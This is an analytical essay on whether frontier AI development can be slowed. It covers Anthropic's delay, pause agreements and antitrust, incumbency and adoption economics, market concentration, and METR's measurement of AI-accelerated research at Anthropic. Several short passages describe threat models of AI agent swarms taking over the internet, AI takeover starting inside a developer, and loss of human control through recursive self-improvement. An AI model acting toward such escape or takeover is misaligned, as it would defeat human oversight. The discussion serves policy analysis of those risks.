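Anthropic's delay is a better test, because no incident forced it. The company had planned to start initial training of its next models in November, but on 30 November Amodei announced that it would wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. More than 100 employees, including several senior leaders of model development, are moving to safety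 and security work.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the race model, a leader can take precautions only while its lead lasts, and six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic may lose less ground than that, since it can keep improving its existing models in the meantime. Anthropic itself will decide whether it has made enough progress by January.

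Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is some evidence against the theory that shareholders force AI companies to hurry. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had spread over the weekend, and these may have moved the price more than the delay did.

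### Can a careful company start a race to the top?

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he explains how his race to the top is meant to counteract it. A careful company can publish safety methods that rivals can copy, release risk reports that help the public oversee the industry, and attract the best researchers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward.

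If he is right, safety slows a company less than the race model assumes, because it brings in talent and customers. Suppose that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by *k* instead of 1. By the same reasoning as before, the leader's safety level is then Δ/(*ke*), so halving *k* doubles it, up to the maximum of 1. With two teams at maximal enmity, this would lower the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

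But founding a careful company also adds a competitor, and in the model a third team raises the risk from 67% to 75%. To bring the risk back to 67%, the newcomer would have to make safety about a quarter cheaper for everyone. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

The events of 2026 give his argument mixed support. Anthropic agreed in September to accept embedded evaluators, and later that month several rivals signed a White House accord that recommends similar steps. They may have been following Anthropic's example, but they had also just seen the attack on Hugging Face and were dealing with a government that wanted their signatures. In August, OpenAI had set the example by slowing down, while Anthropic argued that its own safeguards were strong enough for it to carry on.

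Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and some argue that it has pushed the industry closer to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a large improvement in its Gemini models. Amodei has an obvious stake in the strategy, and his evidence about recruits is strongest for practices that barely slow development, such as publishing a risk report.

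Amodei wants the law to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help to build the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which is a rough measure of how far it will go without a law that also binds its competitors.

### The attempt to agree on a slower pace

The heads of competing companies have said they would rather slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. OpenAI had already proposed, in *AI progress and recommendations*, that frontier companies agree on shared safety principles, and had asked whether the whole field should slow down as AI came closer to improving itself.

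In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei argued for acting now because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that even one or two extra years, if researchers used them well, could greatly reduce the danger.

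Under his plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Evaluators come first because they can check whether companies keep their promises. They could also reduce the problem that Fudenberg and Koh identified, since companies would find it harder to hide a new model from outsiders working in their offices. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, although critics warned that intervention would mainly protect incumbents.

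On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI published more detailed proposals. Amodei asked Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the 60-to-90-day wait. It would also block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had kept pace.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. But training by trial and error can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss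 dangerous progress.

OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated. Those gaps matter because in Gan's model every company would gain by breaking a voluntary pledge. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about agreements without a government, but only if the danger is large enough and the companies can see what their rivals are doing.

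A US law would bind all American companies but not their Chinese competitors. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Three successive 90-day waits would take about nine months, enough to use up much or all of that lead if Chinese developers did not slow down too. This is one reason he opposes a full pause and wants international talks.

### Antitrust law as an obstacle

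American companies could break the law by agreeing to slow down together. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay new products could be one. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested.

Courts have been sceptical of the argument that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that an engineers' association could not defend its ban on price competition between members by arguing that such competition would lead to shoddy, unsafe work. A 1969 case is even closer to an agreement between AI companies to slow down. The Justice Department accused the largest US carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled by accepting a court order.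 Pollution controls protected the public, however, whereas AI companies would be slowing down a technology that might endanger it.

Companies can sometimes cooperate on safety legally. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which the authorities weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition. Companies that share a method for detecting deceptive models therefore run much less legal risk than companies that agree on when to train their next models, but agreements on when to train would do more to slow a race.

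On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to AP, they alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something, since executives may hold the same opinion without conspiring. US law also generally protects companies that jointly lobby for new rules. Even a weak case could discourage cooperation. A plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages, so a company's lawyers may advise it to stay out of private talks about timing that a court could later treat as evidence of a conspiracy.

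Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies could learn from guidance which discussions the authorities consider acceptable, but customers could still sue them. An exemption would give companies more protection, but they might use safety meetings to coordinate prices or keep out smaller rivals.

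Congress could avoid much of this problem by imposing a waiting period, because companies would then not need to agree with each other about when to proceed. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody used a new model early, because a company that secretly did so would gain a head start over rivals that obeyed the law.

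## Whether incumbents and slow institutions could block transformative AI

AI companies find it hard to slow down together, but other forces might slow them anyway. A company that makes a lot of money from an older product may not want to replace it, and hospitals, banks and ministries can take years to change how they work. If these forces were strong enough, they might delay transformative AI by decades or prevent it altogether.

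### Why a dominant firm may hold back a new technology

Suppose a firm earns 80 from its product. A new product would make the old one obsolete, earn 100 and cost 50 to develop. The firm would lose the 80, so it would gain only 20 and declines to spend the 50. A newcomer has no old profits to lose, so it invests because it would gain the full 100.

An incumbent gains less than a newcomer from a new technology because it would be replacing its own profits. Economists call this the *replacement effect*, and the argument goes back to *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962). If the old profit is *P* and the new one is *P*′, the incumbent gains *P*′ − *P* and the newcomer gains *P*′. *Creative Disruption* (Clement, 2008) adds that incumbents may be reluctant because switching to a new technology often disrupts production for a while, which costs a highly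 profitable firm more than a less profitable one.

The gap between the two gains cannot exceed *P*, however good the invention is. The replacement effect therefore matters less as the new product becomes more profitable. In the example, the newcomer gains five times as much as the incumbent. If the new product would earn 10,000 instead of 100, the newcomer would gain less than 1% more than the incumbent. A dominant firm may have good reason to hold back a slightly better chatbot, but much less reason to hold back AI that could do a large share of all paid work.

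Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could invent. He wrote that a temporary monopoly, which newcomers can challenge with their own inventions, is closer to competition. The leading AI companies have at most a temporary monopoly, since their rivals are usually only months behind.

### How the threat of a rival reverses the result

The incumbent gains only 20 because it expects to keep its 80 if it does nothing. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered the case where a newcomer might develop the product first. Suppose the newcomer's success would cut the incumbent's profit to 30 and earn the newcomer 40. The incumbent would then earn 100 if it got there first and 30 if it didn't, so it would pay up to 70 to be first, while the newcomer would pay no more than 40. The incumbent can outbid the newcomer because a single seller earns more (100) than two competing sellers earn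 together (70).

The newcomer is a real threat only if the product costs less than 40 to develop. Say that it costs 35, and that the incumbent thinks the newcomer will succeed with probability *q* unless the incumbent gets there first. If the incumbent does nothing, it can expect to earn

80(1 − *q*) + 30*q* = 80 − 50*q*.

Developing the technology first earns 100, so it is worth 20 + 50*q*, which exceeds the cost of 35 once *q* is above 30%. A dominant firm may therefore neglect a technology for years and then hurry to develop it, even though the product's cost and value have not changed.

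*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, explains that this result holds only if the firm that spends the most is nearly certain to win and the winner gets an exclusive right to the technology, such as a patent. If research is uncertain and the new product would make the old one obsolete, the incumbent tends to invest less than its challenger, since it may keep its old profits for some time anyway. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant 1982) objects that firms can sell patents, in which case a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race.

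No AI company has a patent that keeps others from building large language models. Being first therefore gives an incumbent less protection than in Gilbert and Newbery's model. But if several other companies are working on the same technology, holding back does not protect the incumbent's old profits either.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. By 2021 the company had a fluent chatbot called LaMDA but did not release it to the general public. Google earned about $162 billion from search advertising in 2022. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements, and each answer cost more to produce than a page of links. No competitor seemed close to taking Google's users, so *q* was low.

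OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google opened a rival chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months later and merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023. It later put AI-written answers at the top of its search results, where they compete with its own advertisements.

By then Google could no longer be first, so it had no reason to pay the full 70. But an incumbent whose profit is already falling to 30 would still pay up to 30 for a product that let it earn 60, because investing no longer means giving up the original 80.

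Google had other reasons for its early caution. Its executives told employees in December 2022 that mistakes by a chatbot could damage Google's reputation more than a small startup's. Two months later, Bard made a factual error in promotional material, and Google's parent, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Worry about either reputation or advertising revenue would have led Google to wait before ChatGPT and hurry afterwards, so this case cannot show how much each mattered.

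Google's caution delayed the release of its own chatbot but did little to slow the technology. OpenAI built ChatGPT on Google's transformer architecture, and two LaMDA researchers left to found the chatbot startup Character.AI. A reluctant incumbent could block transformative AI only if it also stopped everyone else from building it.

### Killer acquisitions

A company can stop a competitor by buying it and shutting down its work. In 2013 the drug company Questcor, which had a monopoly on a hormone treatment for infantile spasms, bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor and did not develop it. To find out how often this happens, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, tracked more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies across two and a half decades, including after changes of ownership.

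A deal counted as overlapping if the acquired drug was in the same therapeutic class as one of the buyer's drugs and worked by the same mechanism. Buyers were 23.4% less likely to continue developing overlapping drugs than other drugs they acquired. Before the acquisitions, the two groups of drugs were developed at similar rates.

To estimate the number of killer acquisitions, the researchers compared how often projects showed signs of development in a given year. The adjusted rate was 13.4% for overlapping acquired projects and 17.5% for other acquired projects. Suppose that a fraction *n* of the overlapping deals were pure killer acquisitions, with no chance of development, and that the rest were ordinary. Then

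13.4% = (1 − *n*) × 17.5%,

which makes *n* 23.4%. Overlapping projects made up 22.7% of all acquired projects, so about 5.3% of all acquisitions were killer acquisitions. Using the 19.9% rate for projects that nobody acquired raises the estimate to 7.4%. That amounts to between 46 and 63 deals a year.

The researchers could not observe the buyers' motives directly, but several patterns support their interpretation. The drop in development was concentrated where the buyer had few competitors and where its own patent had years to run. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the size threshold for notifying US antitrust authorities. Buyers discontinued about 95% of projects acquired just below that threshold and 83% of those just above it. Most buyers were also not acquiring companies for their staff, since only 22% of the acquired firms' inventors went to work for them. The overall effect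 on innovation is less clear, because the hope of being bought may encourage people to found companies.

An equivalent in AI would be a company buying a startup whose product threatened its own and then ending work the startup would otherwise have continued. Shutting down the product would not be enough evidence of this, because technology companies often buy startups for their employees, who might go on to build something similar for the buyer. Cunningham and colleagues expect such deals to be harder to study in technology, where patents are weaker, employees matter more and data are scarcer.

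Microsoft's 2024 deal with the AI startup Inflection shows how hard it can be to tell whether an incumbent wants to remove a competitor or use its staff. Microsoft paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models, and hired most of the startup's employees. Inflection then turned from its consumer chatbot to business customers. Microsoft had removed much of a competitor without formally buying it, although Britain's competition authority treated the deal as a merger and cleared it. But Microsoft put one of Inflection's founders in charge of its own consumer AI, so it was probably paying for the team.

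Even a true killer acquisition would probably delay AI less than it would delay a drug. A buyer can acquire the exclusive rights to a drug, but an AI startup's competitors may be only months behind it with similar methods. A dominant firm would have to keep buying competitors, including some that are too expensive or that a foreign government would not let it buy. It could do more lasting damage by closing a startup with an unusually safe but less profitable design, because other companies might have no reason to copy that design.

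### The case that AI will spread slowly

Even if nobody blocks the technology, people may take a long time to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, transformative technologies that they still consider "normal".

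They distinguish *invention*, the development of better AI methods, from *innovation*, the development of products that use those methods, and *adoption*, the decision to use the products. Different things limit the speed of each. Before a hospital can diagnose patients with a new model that has passed a medical exam, somebody has to build a product that works with the hospital's records, a regulator may have to approve it, and doctors have to learn when to trust it. Doctors learn this mostly from experience, which takes time.

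Factories were similarly slow to benefit from electricity. Many first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The larger gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

People whose work is at stake can add to the delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) mention bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. A profession that writes its own licensing rules can hold off a competitor more effectively than a company that can rely only on its market share.

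*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects could arrive slowly at first and still differ in kind from those of earlier technologies such as electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor have since stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

### What the adoption data show

About 18% of US firms used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a Census Bureau survey. Firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Adoption was much higher, at 50% to 60%, among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

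Individuals appear to be ahead of their employers in using AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. The share of firms using AI is 18% when a firm with five employees counts as much as one with 50,000, and 32% when firms are weighted by employment. This difference in counting explains much of the gap between individuals and firms. Some of the rest may come from people who use a chatbot without their employer's knowledge.

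Generative AI has spread quickly by historical standards. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of US households, and telephones took about six. Three years after ChatGPT's release, 41% of people reported using generative AI for work. But opening an account is much faster than wiring a house, so the comparison is biased in AI's favor. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* also reports that, on net, only 4% of firms expect to start using AI over the next three years.

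The number of AI users doesn't measure how much each of them uses it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined sales grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026 and now run at about $108 billion a year, or 0.1% of world output. Six more quarters of growth at that rate would bring them to 1%. Such fast growth seldom lasts, but it shows that spending on AI can rise quickly even if few new firms adopt it.

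Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks but early and mixed evidence of gains across the whole economy. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but does not yet confirm it, because an economy five years from transformation might look much the same as one thirty years from it.

### Slow use and slow progress

AI can improve quickly while most of the economy makes little use of it. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could hardly program four years earlier and now produces most of the leading AI companies' code. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticised Google for not releasing the code, the logs or the thousands of lines of instructions. They still counted the project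 as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

The same researchers doubt that AI can fully automate AI research. They see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked results and its progress on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers, Kapoor and colleagues report. This is evidence that AI could not do all of this research at the time of the tests, but that may soon change, given the self-improvement Google DeepMind has since reported. Automating only the easily checked parts of research could also speed it up a great deal.

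AI companies also face few of the obstacles that slow other organisations. Their engineers already know how to use the models, they can change how they work without a regulator's approval, and they can try a new model before anyone else can buy it. If AI R&D automation leads to an intelligence explosion, it could do so while most insurers and hospitals are still running pilot projects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that his framework might stop applying after a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, but he does not think any milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

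Slow adoption could still delay frontier AI development by reducing the money available for it. If customers buy less than investors expect, AI companies will find it harder to pay for chips once they have spent the money they have already raised. But a company short of customers might put more of its computing power into research, hoping that a better model will sell.

### Which way inertia cuts

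Slow institutions can hold back AI's benefits more than its dangers. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and he expects AI to overload that process with new candidates. Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to test drugs faster. But a criminal needs no approval to attack a hospital's computers with AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology.

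Inertia can also keep an AI company developing new models, because it must pay for the data centres it has contracted for whether or not it trains another model. The replacement effect weakens the incentive to continue, because a company that already earns billions from its current models gains less from better ones than a newcomer would. But if strong competitors are close behind, the company cannot expect to keep those billions by waiting. A developer with no serious rivals would have more reason to wait, at least until it saw an opportunity worth far more than its existing profits.

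Governments are slower than the companies they oversee. Amodei points out that AI can change beyond recognition in the several years Congress may need to act. Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried about hasty emergency measures that bypass normal democratic procedures. They would rather governments strengthened society's defences, for example against cyberattacks, but concede governments have been reluctant to pay for this.

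How much inertia protects people depends on the form that loss of control takes. Gradual disempowerment requires firms and ministries to hand over their work to AI, so slow adoption delays it. A power grab could succeed with far less adoption if the army or a few important ministries came to depend on one company's systems. An AI takeover that began inside a developer might not require anyone else to adopt AI, and a slow government would have less chance of stopping it.

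## How an AI lead and its profits concentrate in a few companies

If neither agreements between rivals nor slow institutions stop AI from advancing, it matters how many companies are developing it. The cost of building AI already favours a few large developers. AI that speeds up AI research could reduce their number further, because a lead of a few months would give a company a much larger advantage than it does today.

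### Why large developers have an advantage

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving one customer costs $50 a year. To recover both costs within a year, a developer with 10 million customers must charge each of them $150, while one with 100 million can charge $60. The larger company can charge $100 and make a good profit, but the smaller one would not recover its training costs within the year at that price. If the next model costs $10 billion to train, the break-even prices become $1,050 and $150, so the gap between them grows tenfold.

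The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards *natural monopoly*, in which one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they found fierce competition among the leading developers but warned that it might not last. A general model can work for lawyers, programmers and hospitals, so its owner can spread the cost of training it over many markets. Korinek and Vipra also worried about companies that own several stages of production, since a cloud provider with its own model has a reason to favour that model over its customers' models.

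The cost of running a model grows with the number of customers, so a small company is at less of a disadvantage than it would be in ordinary software. The number of developers a market can support also depends on how much money it brings in. If customers pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, six developers can break even if each spends $5 billion on new models, but only two can if each has to spend $15 billion. So far, revenue has grown fast enough to keep several companies near the frontier, with investors covering the losses.

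The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on computing for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 on such runs and the rest on experiments. A follower that learns which experiments worked can skip many of the failures. This is probably one reason leads have been short, along with distillation and open-weight models.

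### Who makes and owns the chips

The supply of AI chips depends on even fewer companies than the supply of models. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it sold 44 of them in 2024, according to its annual report. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC took about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need.

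Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, reported about $194 billion in data-centre revenue for the fiscal year ending in January 2026. It keeps more than 70 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs. A company would struggle to sustain that margin if its customers could easily buy elsewhere.

None of these suppliers is a leading developer of AI models, so their market shares do not directly give the AI companies power. But when chips are scarce, suppliers have to choose whom to serve first, and they have reason to favour buyers that can commit billions of dollars years ahead. Large cloud providers accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2025. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which Anthropic rents.

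Figures for who owns finished computing capacity are less reliable, partly because owners do not announce every cluster. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their data set in March 2025 and China 15%. Companies owned 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019. The data set covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Still, a university or a small country would find it very hard to train a frontier model without renting from one of a few American companies.

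### How success pays for the next model

A company with a better model earns more, and it spends the money on chips and data to build an even better one. Cunningham and colleagues usually discuss this loop in terms of a whole economy, but they add that it is clearly already happening inside individual AI companies.

Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth has slowed since then, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues each grew by almost half in the third quarter, which is still nearly fivefold a year.

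Customers also supply information. When an agent makes mistakes in a bank's bookkeeping, its developer can learn from them what to train the next model on, if the bank's contract permits it. A company with plenty of chips can also attract researchers, because they can try more of their ideas there.

The same loops work against a company that falls behind, but it may have years to recover. Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investment still funds most of AI developers' spending, so a company can keep buying chips for as long as investors believe in it. So far, the loops have given a few companies an advantage, but no single company has captured the market.

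### What a lead of three months is worth

Suppose two companies improve along the same path, one *L* months behind the other. If capability doubles every *D* months, the leader's AI is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower's. Capability here has to be a quantity that can double, such as the amount of research that AI can do on a given number of chips.

| Length of lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
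|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 months | 1.68 | 2.8 | 8 | 512 |

If AI capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader 19% more capable, which a follower could make up for with more chips or better salespeople. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader eight times as capable. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next models would then set it back by a factor of almost 3, so each week of caution loses more ground in a faster race. For comparison, the middle of Amodei's range for the American lead over China is nine months.

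The table assumes that the follower speeds up too and stays the same number of months behind. If only the leader doubles its pace, it will make two years' worth of ordinary progress in the next year while the follower makes one, and a three-month lead will grow to 15 months. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on whether followers have AI researchers as good as the leader's.

### When research speeds itself up

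Automating AI R&D could shorten the time it takes for AI software to double in efficiency. If a company's AI does all of its research on a fixed number of chips, then each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. But the easy improvements come first, so the next doubling takes more work.

Let *r* be the number of times the software doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. Each doubling of the software then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before it. Since the research also runs twice as fast, each doubling takes

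2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

times as long as the last. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 8.5 and the third takes 6. On paper, the software would improve without limit within 41 months, though in practice it would run into physical limits first. If *r* is 0.5, the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four, and the acceleration fizzles out.

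Software progress can sustain its own acceleration only if *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input, is greater than 1. Davidson and Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1. They start from an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two thirds every year, which means software efficiency triples. Research input has also roughly tripled each year, so efficiency has doubled about once for each doubling of input.

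AI does not yet do all AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much a better model raises research productivity. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate since the arrival of coding agents is 9%, so progress is not yet self-sustaining, although the feedback from better models to research has been getting stronger.

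This conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of software progress. The highest estimate they cite is tenfold a year. If that is right and their other figures hold, *r* is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop is already self-sustaining. Two of the economists write in a note for METR (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### What METR found at Anthropic

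METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has since examined Anthropic's progress from the inside. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that the public had until then relied mainly on the companies themselves for details of their progress. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models for the work.

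METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training, headcount and the company's use of AI. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

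On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR's main measure, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's figure may be higher because its earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

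METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors helped in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life" there.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld information that could accelerate other developers. This is a sensible precaution against a faster race, but a company protecting a commercial lead would redact the same things, so outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. The redactions also prevent them from checking METR's central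 conclusion.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the factor exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

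Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration at roughly twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research. On 10 November the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument starts from the fact that models improve through both better software and more training compute. Figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrate this first step. Training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms and better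 use of finished models each added a factor of 3, for a ninefold gain from software. At these rates, a company would have to make its software improve about 2.7 times as fast to double overall growth without buying chips any faster.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research labour must grow by the square of the software speed-up, which is about 7-fold in this example. Cotra uses a range of 4 to 9, then raises it to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

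Self-reports of this kind are weak evidence, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on how chips and labour combine. Kwa (2026) instead starts from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree. Kwa's estimate is a lower limit for an earlier period, so it is consistent with a figure of 10 but does little to support it.

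Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds this plausible and notes that METR's staff had not expected such a large speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

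AI progress can also speed up without a feedback loop, because a new technique can raise the pace for a while even if people developed it without AI's help. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

### What could stop the loop

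Experiments may be the main limit on AI progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily an AI company can replace computing with research labour, and their two models gave opposite answers. In the baseline model, labour substitutes well for computing, so a million AI researchers could make rapid progress with the chips they have. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour can hardly replace computing at all, so the AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results. Which model is right depends largely on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones.

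The loop could also stall because AI helps with only part of the work. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it cannot, then even making the first process free would only halve the cost of training, and the gains would end there. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts like this. Their example is low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so its efficiency can at most double.

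AI might also become very good at improving its own algorithms, where results are easy to check, without getting much better at running a business. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it provides little evidence about this difference.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's judgment is the most relevant one available, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

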